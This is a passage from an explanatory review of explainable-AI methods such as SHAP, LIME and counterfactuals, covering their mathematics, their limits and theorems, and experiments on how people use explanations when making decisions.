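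The analyst supplies the black box, the case to explain and a set of other cases for comparison, usually from the training data. The calculation starts from the average prediction for the comparison cases and adds the applicant's facts one at a time. The phone company's average is 6.8%. Among people who missed a payment, 40% also have high debt, so their average prediction is 0.4 × 27% + 0.6 × 12% = 18%. Among people with high debt, 20% missed a payment, so their average is 0.2 × 27% + 0.8 × 7% = 11%. The prediction is 27% when both facts are known.

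What each fact adds depends on which one comes first, so SHAP averages over the possible orders.

| Order | Missed payment adds | High debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | 11.2 points (6.8% to 18%) | 9 points (18% to 27%) |
| High debt first | 16 points (11% to 27%) | 4.2 points (6.8% to 11%) |
| Average (Shapley value) | 13.6 points | 6.6 points |

The two Shapley values sum to 20.2 points, which is exactly the difference between the applicant's 27% and the average of 6.8%. For any number of features, the formula is:

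φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the share of feature i, and n is the number of features. The sum runs over every group S of features without i, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the average prediction for people who match the applicant on the features in S. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, this fraction is one half for both groups.

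Many methods explain a prediction as a sum of one number per feature. Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values do this while meeting three conditions. The numbers must add up to the prediction, and a missing feature must get zero. A feature's number also must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are. LIME's usual settings can break the first and third conditions. For example, the phone applicant's coefficients add up to 25.9% instead of 27%. Lundberg and Lee also worked out which weights make LIME's regression return Shapley values, and called the resulting method KernelSHAP.

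Exact calculation quickly becomes slow, because each extra feature doubles the number of groups, and 20 features form more than a million. KernelSHAP therefore estimates the values from a sample of groups. For models built from decision trees, including boosted trees, a faster algorithm called TreeSHAP uses the trees' structure (*XALIGN*, 2026) and can calculate the values exactly.

### Counterfactual explanations

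A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender that refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells them it would have approved the loan if they earned £45,000. The applicant can use this information without understanding the model.

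To find a counterfactual, a program needs the real case x, the black box f and the desired output y′. It searches for an altered case x′ that minimises:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part is large when the prediction is far from the target, and the second measures how much the altered case differs from the real one. The program keeps raising λ until the prediction is close enough to the target. To measure the difference, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies, then add up the results. This favours changing only a few features, so the explanation usually fits into a sentence.

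The choice of distance affects which counterfactual the search finds. Wachter and colleagues tested the method on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance-exam score and race. With an ordinary squared distance, the search produced a counterfactual with an earlier grade average of −1.6 for one student. With the adjusted distance, it kept the earlier grades the same and changed the exam score. For the two black students in the example, it also changed their race to white, which revealed that the network used race. The counterfactuals for the white students left race unchanged even though the network was the same, so a counterfactual that doesn't mention race is no evidence that the model doesn't use it.

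For the phone applicant, a counterfactual letter could read, "If your debts were no more than twice your monthly income, your predicted chance of default would be 12% and we would have offered you a contract." Removing the missed payment would also reverse the decision. If distance is measured by the number of facts changed, the two counterfactuals are equally close, so the search may return the missed payment, which the applicant can't change. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals and taking into account which facts they can change.

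SHAP assigns 13.6 points to the missed payment, which the applicant can't change if the record is correct, and only 6.6 to the debt, which the applicant can pay down. Paying off the debt would lower the prediction by 15 points, from 27% to 12%, which is below the company's 20% threshold. Someone who subtracts 6.6 from 27 would instead get 20.4% and wrongly conclude that paying off the debt isn't enough. The 6.6 correctly measures how far the debt moves the prediction away from the average applicant's, but the refused applicant wants to know what would happen if they paid.

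A counterfactual is true of the model because the program has run the altered case through it. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that this avoids having to judge how good an approximation is. But the counterfactual applies only to one model with everything else held constant, so it may stop being true if the company retrains the network, or if the applicant pays off the debt by missing another bill. For photographs, the nearest input with a different classification often looks identical to the original, so a person may learn nothing from an accurate counterfactual.

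### Whether an explanation can match the model

LIME explains the black box with a simpler model, and Rudin argues that any such explanation must sometimes be wrong. If it matched the black box in every case, the black box would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and people who can't tell when it is wrong have no good reason to trust either the explanation or the black box.

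A high rate of agreement can hide a serious error. The explanation "We refuse people who have missed a payment" matches the phone company's decision for 88% of applicants. It is wrong for the other 12%, who have missed a payment but don't have high debt. They make up 60% of applicants who have missed a payment, but overall agreement is still high because most applicants have never missed one.

Ribeiro and colleagues accept that an explanation usually can't be completely faithful without describing the whole model, so they aim only for accuracy near one case. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing the reader the result. A partial explanation can still be useful. In one of their examples, a program that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism was right on 94% of test messages, but LIME showed that it relied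 on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. A developer needs only a few clues like this to find a fault in the data, and can check them against the data itself.

These methods may be best suited to debugging. Mitros and Mac Namee (2018) observed in their survey, *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models*, that most of them seem to provide a way to debug a model, with interpretation following from that. The phone applicant is in a weaker position than a developer because they have one letter and no access to the model or the training data.

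An explanation can also predict a model's output well while using different features. Rudin's example is an analysis of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores. Race affected the linear model's result even after accounting for age and criminal history, so ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be non-linear and may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

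A linear model used to explain a risk score can wrongly suggest that the score depends on race. Suppose the score uses only age, falling steeply between 18 and 25 and then levelling off. A straight line can't fit that curve, so its estimates for young people are wrong. If one racial group is younger on average, giving race a weight can reduce the linear model's errors. A defendant who was told that their score was high because of their race would then have a false account of the calculation.

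Rudin can't prove that COMPAS ignores race, because the model is secret. Such proof also wouldn't settle whether it treats groups equally. Wachter and colleagues think that statistics on many decisions are likely to be the best way to find systematic bias, and that explanations of individual decisions are less suitable. Rudin would call models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions", a term that doesn't suggest they describe how the black box works.

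Some explanations are accurate but leave out too much to be useful. Rudin shows two heat maps of the same photograph of a husky, one marking the areas that mattered for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". They look almost the same. A viewer can tell which part of the picture the network used, but not why that part led to the label "Siberian husky".

### Disagreement between methods

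Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction, and the results often conflict. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One participant described a loan refusal for which one explanation showed a bankruptcy making refusal more likely and another showed it making refusal less likely.

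Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement among LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as an input changes. On a neural network trained to reproduce COMPAS risk categories from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement tended to be worse on German credit data with 20 features, and worse still on news articles, where in most comparisons the two methods put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. Agreement was sometimes good, as on photographs divided into regions, where LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation).

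The 2022 experiments used older models, but the problem persists. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) applied LIME and SHAP to a credit-risk system with 17 features. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important features but ordered them differently. LIME's top feature, home ownership, ranked eleventh under SHAP. Averaging the two rankings would not help, because the result would depend on how the analyst scaled them.

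*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that methods that compute different quantities should give different numbers. In the phone example, LIME gives the missed payment 16.7 points and SHAP gives it 13.6. Neither is wrong, because LIME approximates the predictions near the applicant, while SHAP divides up the difference from the average. Before anyone reports a disagreement, the paper recommends checking that both methods explain the same output, use the same comparison cases and have enough samples.

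On this defence, none of the methods has to be wrong, but people who use them often don't know which quantity they need. In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants commonly chose a method because of its theory or how recently it appeared, because its answer matched their intuition, or because people generally use it for tabular data. Of the fourteen participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven followed a personal rule of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two measured how well each explanation matched the model. If specialists choose this way, a non-expert who receives only the chosen explanation has little chance of judging it.

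Some of the variation is random. LIME uses randomly altered copies of the case, so it can give different answers when an analyst runs it twice. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeated runs than KernelSHAP. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also found SHAP more stable, and notes that LIME takes more computing than TreeSHAP. Calculating SHAP values exactly removes the randomness, and is possible for tree models and for any model with few enough features. Krishna and colleagues got exact values for the seven COMPAS features by trying all 128 combinations.

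An explanation can also change when the model changes. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that models that make the same predictions can still have different SHAP values. The models may really use the features differently, so this is not a failure of SHAP. But many models often fit the same data almost equally well, so the reasons in a refusal letter may depend on which model the company happened to choose.

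### The choice of comparison

Exact Shapley values still depend on the comparison cases. Mittelstadt and colleagues ask of a feature's contribution, "compared to what?" A lender's model requires a salary as input, so anyone measuring the effect of an applicant's salary has to substitute another one, and no substitute is obviously correct. The table below shows the results of repeating the phone company's SHAP calculation with four comparison groups.

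| Comparison group | Average prediction | Missed payment | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 6.8% | 13.6 points | 6.6 points |
| Applicants with neither problem | 2% | 15 points | 10 points |
| Applicants who missed a payment | 18% | 0 points | 9 points |
| Applicants with high debt | 11% | 16 points | 0 points |

Every row is exact and adds up to 27%. In the third row the missed payment contributes nothing, because everyone in the comparison group has one too. This is the right comparison for an applicant who asks why the company refused them when it accepted a friend who had also missed a payment. It would mislead an applicant who wanted to know whether the missed payment mattered, since without it they would have got the contract. An explanation that doesn't name its comparison group is incomplete, and a company could pick the group that makes its decision look best. Developers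 can also deliberately build models whose explanations hide what the models rely on.

Related features require another choice. Suppose the network also receives a third fact, whether the applicant has a store card, and ignores it. Suppose everyone with high debt has a store card and nobody else does. Under the definition used so far, learning about the card changes the average prediction as much as learning about the debt. The Shapley values become 14.4 for the missed payment, 2.9 for the debt and 2.9 for the card, so the card gets the same share as the debt even though the network ignores it.

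An analyst can avoid this by filling in the unknown facts independently of the known ones, a common shortcut in calculating SHAP values. The store card then gets an attribution of zero. But the calculation now includes the network's predictions for people with high debt and no store card, which are irrelevant because no such people exist.

The way a company stores its data can change how its decisions are explained. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* tested this by replacing one continuous feature, age, with age bands and leaving the classifier unchanged. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, but in 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the test, the SHAP value for age changed substantially while the class stayed the same. Two applicants with the same decision could get different explanations because one company records ages in years and another in ten-year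 groups.

### Impossibility results

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that for some questions, changing the comparison group cannot fix the method. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. First, the numbers must sum to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the comparison cases. Second, if the model adds up a separate curve for each feature, a feature's number must depend only on its own curve. Both SHAP and Integrated Gradients have these properties. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's sensitivity along a path from a comparison case to the case being explained.

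The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the prediction would change if one feature changed slightly, for example whether it would go up or down. If the model comes from a flexible enough family, such as neural networks of moderate size, no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to answer this better than random guessing.

A model with a single feature shows why. Suppose a lender's network uses only the ratio of debt to income. It predicts a 27% risk for an applicant with a ratio of 2.5, and its average prediction is 6.8%. The Shapley value of the ratio must be the whole difference, 20.2 percentage points, because the model has no other features. In one possible network, the risk falls as soon as the ratio drops below 2.5. In another, the risk rises slightly as the ratio drops to 2.2 and only then falls, while small differences elsewhere keep the average at 6.8%. The applicant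 sees 20.2 in both cases and can't tell whether paying off a little debt would help or hurt. The proof of the theorem likewise changes the model far from the applicant to give the attribution any chosen value. The theorem is about exact Shapley values, so calculating them exactly doesn't help.

The theorem doesn't apply to every model; the standard methods correctly recover the behaviour of a linear model, for example. A method could also fail on some possible networks but work on real ones, which may not behave as strangely as those in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on five tables, one of them about credit approval, and three sets of images. They tested whether each method could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost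 all the experiments. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, though not reliably, and every method was close to guessing on the images.

These results matter because people do read attributions this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the result. That doesn't follow, just as the zero in the third row of the comparison table doesn't mean that the missed payment had no effect.

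Simpler models can have this problem too. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a further impossibility result when each feature gets its own number, for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. It also shows that giving one number to a whole group of features can avoid the problem. In the store-card example, debt and the card could share a number.

To find out what happens when a feature changes, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest changing it and looking at the model's output. This takes many queries if there are many features. In one example with ten features, and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 queries would detect more than 90% of cases in which a small change mattered, with no false alarms. The phone company's network needs only four queries. A counterfactual search also works by querying the model, so the theorem doesn't undermine it. SHAP values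 still correctly divide the difference between one prediction and an average, but the theorem shows that an applicant shouldn't use them to decide what to change.

### The call for better foundations

By 2026 some leading researchers had concluded that the field was producing methods faster than it was establishing their purpose. In *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and eight colleagues, including Rudin, call on machine-learning researchers to put definitions, tests and practical use ahead of ad-hoc new methods. Their call also covers explanations that language models write for their own answers. They don't want work on methods to stop, and they accept that post-hoc explanation is often the only kind available for many modern models.

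Researchers used a language model to answer a fixed set of questions about 617 explainability papers from three major machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Its answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of a small sample. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. While 56% claimed to test faithfulness, only 11% included a user study. The analysis left out conferences on human-computer interaction, which publish more user studies.

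Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Feature attribution was the most popular kind. Its 24 users named 16 different techniques between them. Asked why they had picked a method, 18 people said it was easy to use or well documented, 16 that it was popular, and 10 that rigorous research supported it. Eight either hadn't checked faithfulness or had assumed it. Fifteen didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 15 had difficulty explaining results to end users.

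Yet 15 of the 34 said the methods had helped significantly, and another 11 said moderately. People who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer the survey, and some may have misunderstood the explanations they liked. The answers are still consistent with the newsgroup example, since debugging and understanding data were among the most common goals. Only three people mentioned complying with regulations.

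Opponents of the call could point out that deep learning also advanced through trial and error, with theory following later. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had benchmarks for measuring whether a new method was more accurate, while research on explanations has no comparable measure of progress.

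## What people do with interpretable models and explanations

Researchers test whether a readable model or an explanation helps people by giving everyone the same predictions and varying only the information shown with them. These experiments have not shown a general advantage for either interpretable models or post-hoc explanations. People often understand a very simple model better when they can see how it works, but this rarely leads them to make better decisions and sometimes leads them to make worse ones.

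### One pricing model shown in four ways

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 American crowd workers in total, who do small online jobs for pay. They preregistered all four, recording their main hypotheses before collecting data. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear model. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, with one exception, the same predictions.

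The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and participants either saw its weights (a "clear" model) or didn't (a black box). The clear two-feature model was easy to apply because it added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a constant.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves. A comparison group had no model. As expected, people with the clear two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed their model's predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did. On typical apartments, people with a model made smaller errors than people without one but larger errors than the model itself, so following it more closely would have helped.

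The last two apartments tested whether people noticed serious mistakes. Both had one bedroom, but a real one had two bathrooms and a made-up one had three. The model ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it priced both far too high. For the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated prediction than people with a black box. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about three times in a thousand. For the two-bathroom apartment, people with no model gave the best estimates.

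| Experiment | Participants | What was new | Did people with a clear model correct large errors less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Real New York prices | Yes, for the three-bathroom apartment |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Yes, for the three-bathroom apartment |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they heard of the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no with it |

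The second experiment used prices typical of the United States, in case New York's had confused people, and the results were almost the same. The third measured how far people changed their minds, using a figure called the weight of advice:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first says $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.1 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The weight was no higher for the clear two-feature model than for the eight-feature black box. It also made no difference whether participants were told that the black box's predictions came from a model or from a human expert.

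### Why visible weights hid the errors

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people with a clear model had too much information to take in, and were too busy with the weights to notice that the apartment was odd. A second possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate while looking at their own guess of the model's prediction. People with a clear model guessed the prediction accurately, but for the odd apartments that prediction was far too high. People with a black box wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed lower, which pulled their final estimates in the right direction.

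The fourth experiment distinguished between the two explanations. Participants didn't have to guess the model's prediction, so they couldn't anchor on that guess. Half of them saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take this into account. Without the message, people with the clear model still corrected the errors less than people with the black-box model, so anchoring on their own guesses can't be the whole explanation. With the message, estimates improved with both models, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

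This fits the overload account but doesn't prove it. The message told people what to look at and what to do about it, so it might have worked whatever the reason for the missed errors. For example, visible weights may have made the high price look justified. An unplanned analysis gives some further support for overload. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights did worst at guessing the model's predictions, worse even than people who weren't shown how it worked. They also strayed furthest from its predictions on typical apartments and made the largest errors.

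These findings suggest that the phone shop's software could warn the employee about unusual applicants, ask for the employee's own judgement before showing the 27%, or keep the scorecard hidden until the employee asks for it. They don't justify keeping the card from a regulator, because an overseer with time to study a model can use the same weights that distract someone handling one case after another. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues themselves found the flaw in the pricing model by looking at how much it added for each bathroom.

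### Two public-policy tasks

The apartment experiments used only one kind of interpretable model. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) compared two kinds with black boxes and found no general advantage for interpretable models. They ran one study with 168 people who worked in school education and another with 168 who worked in property. The education model predicted which Portuguese students would fail their final year of school. The housing model predicted whether a house in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which houses to inspect.

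Each participant used one interpretable model, either a decision tree with its diagram or a linear model with its formula. They also used one black box, a random forest with either SHAP charts or no further explanation. Every version included a ranking of the features by overall importance. For each model, participants predicted how it would classify a particular student or house and named the model's most important feature overall.

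People did about equally well on both questions with interpretable models and black boxes. They were best at predicting the output of the black box without SHAP in the education study and the black box with SHAP in the housing study. They also rated the interpretable models as more confusing.

People who saw decision trees did worst when asked to name the most important feature. Many chose the feature at the top of the diagram, or one at the end of a branch, even though the instructions explained feature importance and the ranking showed the right answer. In the housing study, 71 of the 84 people who saw the linear formula named the house's grade, as did 75 of the 88 who saw SHAP charts. Of the 76 who saw the tree, 30 named living area, 24 the size above ground and 20 the house's grade.

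A feature's position in a decision tree doesn't show its importance, though the top attracts attention because readers start there. The phone company's table can produce a tree that splits on missed payments first or one that splits on debt first. Both trees make the same four predictions, so a reader who judges importance by the first split would draw opposite conclusions from the same model.

The linear formula caused a different problem because it describes the model as a whole. To predict one output, people had to apply it to a particular student or house, and many did this badly. Bell and colleagues and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues both suspect information overload. In the education study, people who said they were confused were much worse at predicting outputs, except with the black box without SHAP.

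The studies are weak evidence that the two kinds of model are equally understandable. Each person answered only one question of each type per model, and someone who guessed a yes-or-no classification would be right half the time, so the studies could easily have missed a real difference. Some participants also misunderstood the question about importance and named the feature that mattered most for the case they were shown. The black boxes came with a ranking of features, so participants had some information about them.

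### Explaining a refused loan

The results of a French experiment favoured the interpretable model. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, John-Mathews (2021) asked 400 adults to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. A quarter got no explanation. Another quarter saw a points system like the phone company's card, with the total needed for approval. The rest learned that a neural network had made the decision, and saw either Shapley values or two counterfactuals, one about the size of the loan and one about its length.

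Participants then answered two questions on each of three topics. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of two. Each question had three options, including "I don't know", so picking at random would average 0.67.

| What participants had to work out | No explanation | Points system | Shapley values | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a fact counted for or against them | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
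| How to improve their chances | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| What the algorithm would do if other facts were different | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

The points system was best for finding out how to get the loan and for generalising to other facts. Shapley values were best for telling which facts had counted against the applicant, but they barely helped people decide what to change, even though people thought they had. Those who saw Shapley values rated their ability to change their application at 4.46 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.97 for people with no explanation. The phone applicant could make the same mistake with the 6.6 points for high debt.

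Counterfactuals helped people decide what to change, but people generalised worse with them than with no explanation. The questions about generalising concerned the applicant's property and past loans, which neither counterfactual mentioned. John-Mathews suggests that counterfactuals draw attention to the few facts they mention, and warns that companies could use them to keep people from noticing other facts.

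This algorithm was hard to predict with common sense. Asking for €3,500 instead of €1,500 improved the chance of approval, which probably explains why people with no explanation scored below chance on that topic. Explanations might have added less with a more predictable algorithm. The paper is also short and preliminary, and no participant had really been refused a loan.

### Why the results differ

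The researchers described all three sets of experiments as measuring understanding, but they gave people different tasks. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked for a price in dollars, which people could work out from two weights after ten rounds of practice. Bell and colleagues asked for a single classification with no practice, and gave everyone a ranking of the features. John-Mathews asked what would happen if a fact about an applicant changed. A points system helps people answer that question because it also applies to other applicants, while Shapley values describe only the decision already made.

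An interpretable model did well when it contained the answer and people could extract it with a little arithmetic. It did badly when extracting the answer took more work, as with all eight apartment weights, or when people misread the display, as with the trees. The phone company's card is fairly easy to use because it has two facts and a total, but a card with 20 facts might not be.

These three sets of experiments don't show that people who understand a model make better decisions with it. Only the apartment study measured decisions, and the people who understood the model best did not make better ones.

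### Counterfactuals that give a range

*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which only 7% of papers proposing counterfactual methods included any user evaluation. Its own experiment compares a counterfactual that gives a single value with one that gives a range. For the phone applicant, a single value would be "if your debts were 1.9 times your monthly income", and a range would be "if your debts were anywhere from zero to twice your monthly income". Both are true, but only the range shows the applicant that the limit is twice their monthly income.

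In the experiment, 236 crowd workers estimated house prices in the Netherlands with help from a random forest. Depending on their group, they saw no explanation, SHAP values, single-value counterfactuals or ranges. The counterfactuals described how a house would have to differ for the model to value it €50,000 lower.

In the first 20 rounds, participants saw the model's prediction and any explanation before estimating the price. Only those who saw ranges did significantly better than those with no explanation. In the next 20 rounds, they predicted both the price and the model's output without help, and no group did significantly better than another. In the last 30 rounds, they chose whether to make the estimate themselves or leave it to the model. When all ten facts about the house were visible, the group that had seen ranges left it to the model more often than the group with no explanation.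 This difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the facts.

The results don't support Röber and colleagues' conclusion that ranges are clearly superior to the other explanations. Ranges did significantly better than no explanation and single values just missed significance, but the groups with explanations didn't differ significantly from one another. The claim that ranges improve understanding of the model is also doubtful, because the people who saw them were no better at predicting what it would do. They may just have made better use of the prediction they were shown.

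### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

A correct explanation can leave someone with a false belief. In the phone example, a letter that mentions only the debt may convince the applicant that debt was the main reason for the refusal. The letter doesn't say this, and by SHAP's measure the missed payment counted for about twice as much.

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested how common such mistakes are. They showed explanations of models that predict the risk of a disease to 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. They used only decision trees and logistic regressions, whose workings can be inspected directly, so that any misunderstanding would come from the reader and not from an unfaithful explanation.

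Everyone saw four kinds of explanation: the model itself, a bar chart of each feature's overall importance, a counterfactual, and a map of how the prediction changes as two features change. For each, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled one statement but gave no information about the other. For example, the bar chart shows that glucose affects a model's predictions most, but not whether more glucose raises or lowers the predicted risk.

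People correctly judged what the explanation showed 85% of the time for the map, 68% for the bar chart, 53% for the counterfactual and 50% for the model itself. They were much worse at recognising what it left out. Even with the counterfactual, which did best on this, only 39% of people recognised that the explanation didn't give them enough information to tell. With the bar chart and the model itself, people who wrongly thought they could tell were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't.

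Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations that are easiest to understand are the most likely to mislead. The map and the bar chart fit this pattern, but people who saw the model itself found it hard to read and also drew conclusions it didn't support. The test may also exaggerate the problem, because survey takers tend to expect questions to have definite answers. Still, a company could easily reduce the risk by stating what an explanation doesn't cover. The phone company's letter could add, "This does not mean that your debts were the only reason, or the main one."

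### Over-reliance

Explanations can also make people more willing to accept a prediction, whether it is right or wrong. Bansal and colleagues reported this pattern in 2021, and *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports it again in an experiment with explanations written by language models. The explanations made people follow an AI's predictions more often, but the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones, and people's decisions were no more accurate on average. With persuasive explanations, people also took longer over each decision, and their decision times were less predictable.

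In the phone shop, for example, the employee sees the same SHAP chart, with 13.6 points for the missed payment, whether the customer really missed a payment or the record is a clerical error. The chart makes the refusal look reasoned in both cases.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and Fok and Weld reply that explanations do help when they make the answer easier to check. People may accept a prediction because checking it would take as long as doing the work themselves. An explanation can shorten the check by pointing to something they can quickly verify. In the phone shop, "missed payment in March, reported by your bank" gives the employee a specific entry to check, while "13.6 points" does not.

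An experiment with blackjack players is consistent with this reply. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) used a neural network that first identifies facts people have names for, such as the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card, and then makes its prediction from them. A player who saw that the network had added up the cards wrongly could ignore its advice.

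The 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, used either an accurate network or one the researchers had deliberately made worse. With the accurate network, players who saw only the suggested move chose the best move 84.6% of the time, and those who also saw the facts chose it 91.0% of the time. With the worse network, the figures were 78.1% and 81.4%. Each group had only about 13 people, and the combined improvement was barely significant on a one-sided test for improvement.

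Some players could also correct the facts and see how the suggested move changed. Those who did so agreed with the network 86.7% of the time, compared with 77.1%, but their moves were not significantly better. Being able to adjust a model may therefore make people agree with it more without improving their judgement.

Even when an explanation is easy to check, people can't use it to verify a forecast. A blackjack player can verify the total of the cards, and the phone employee can verify the missed payment, but nobody can verify today whether the applicant will pay next year's bills. An explanation can expose a wrong input or a reason that makes no sense, but it can't show which applicants with correct records are among the 73% who would have paid.

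### Meta-analyses

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, so it depends less on any one task or group of participants. But its result still depends heavily on which groups are compared. If people given a prediction and an explanation do better than people given neither, the improvement may come from the prediction alone.

The latest meta-analysis, Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined experiments with 4,589 participants to compare decisions made with the support of explainable AI with unaided decisions. An earlier version, Haag (2024), *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, covered classification tasks. It found that people did better when they were given predictions with explanations, but that the explanations were not the main cause of the improvement. The size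 of the effect also varied with the studies' risk of bias, so flaws in the experiments may account for some of the disagreement between them.

This agrees with a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* cites as evidence that explanations often add nothing to the prediction. Researchers can separate the effects of the prediction and the explanation in one experiment by showing the prediction first and the explanation afterwards. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses this design and concludes that the support people need varies by task.

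An average across many experiments could therefore hide tasks in which explanations do help. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that a person and an AI reliably do better together than either would alone when researchers combine their independent judgements statistically. Researchers don't yet understand well when or why this happens if people see the AI's output before they decide, as the phone employee does.

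### Crowd workers and working professionals

Most of these experiments took place online with little at stake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid participants between $1.00 and $2.50, regardless of how accurate their estimates were. The teachers in Bell and colleagues' study had no connection to the students, and John-Mathews's participants only imagined needing a loan. People who don't care about the outcome may accept predictions that they would question at work, so such studies could exaggerate over-reliance. They could also exaggerate the benefits of explanations, because simple tasks with few facts are easier to explain.

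Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) tested this second possibility directly in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, using real data and three fraud analysts who reviewed purchases for a large online retailer. An earlier experiment with the same analysts had found that explanations made them more accurate. But half the purchases in that experiment were fraudulent, all mistakes counted equally, and the analysts could only accept or reject each purchase.

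Amarasinghe and colleagues used the real fraud rate among reviewed purchases, 15%, and let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they do at work. They measured decisions by the revenue lost to mistakes, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. The analysts reviewed 500 purchases under each of seven conditions. Two conditions used deliberately useless explanations, one highlighting random features and the other highlighting irrelevant details such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

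| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 79 seconds |
| Details and the model's risk score | 8.9% | 51 seconds |
| Score and TreeSHAP explanation | 9.7% | 67 seconds |
| Score and TreeInterpreter explanation | 10.0% | 66 seconds |
| Score and LIME explanation | 11.6% | 58 seconds |
| Score and random explanation | 9.0% | 56 seconds |
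| Score and irrelevant explanation | 9.7% | 62 seconds |

The risk score saved the analysts almost half a minute per purchase. Adding a real explanation didn't significantly change the revenue lost, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter (another method for tree-based models) made the analysts significantly slower. Yet the analysts felt more confident in their decisions with real explanations than with the score alone. They noticed that the random and irrelevant explanations were poor and reported less confidence with them, but lost no more money.

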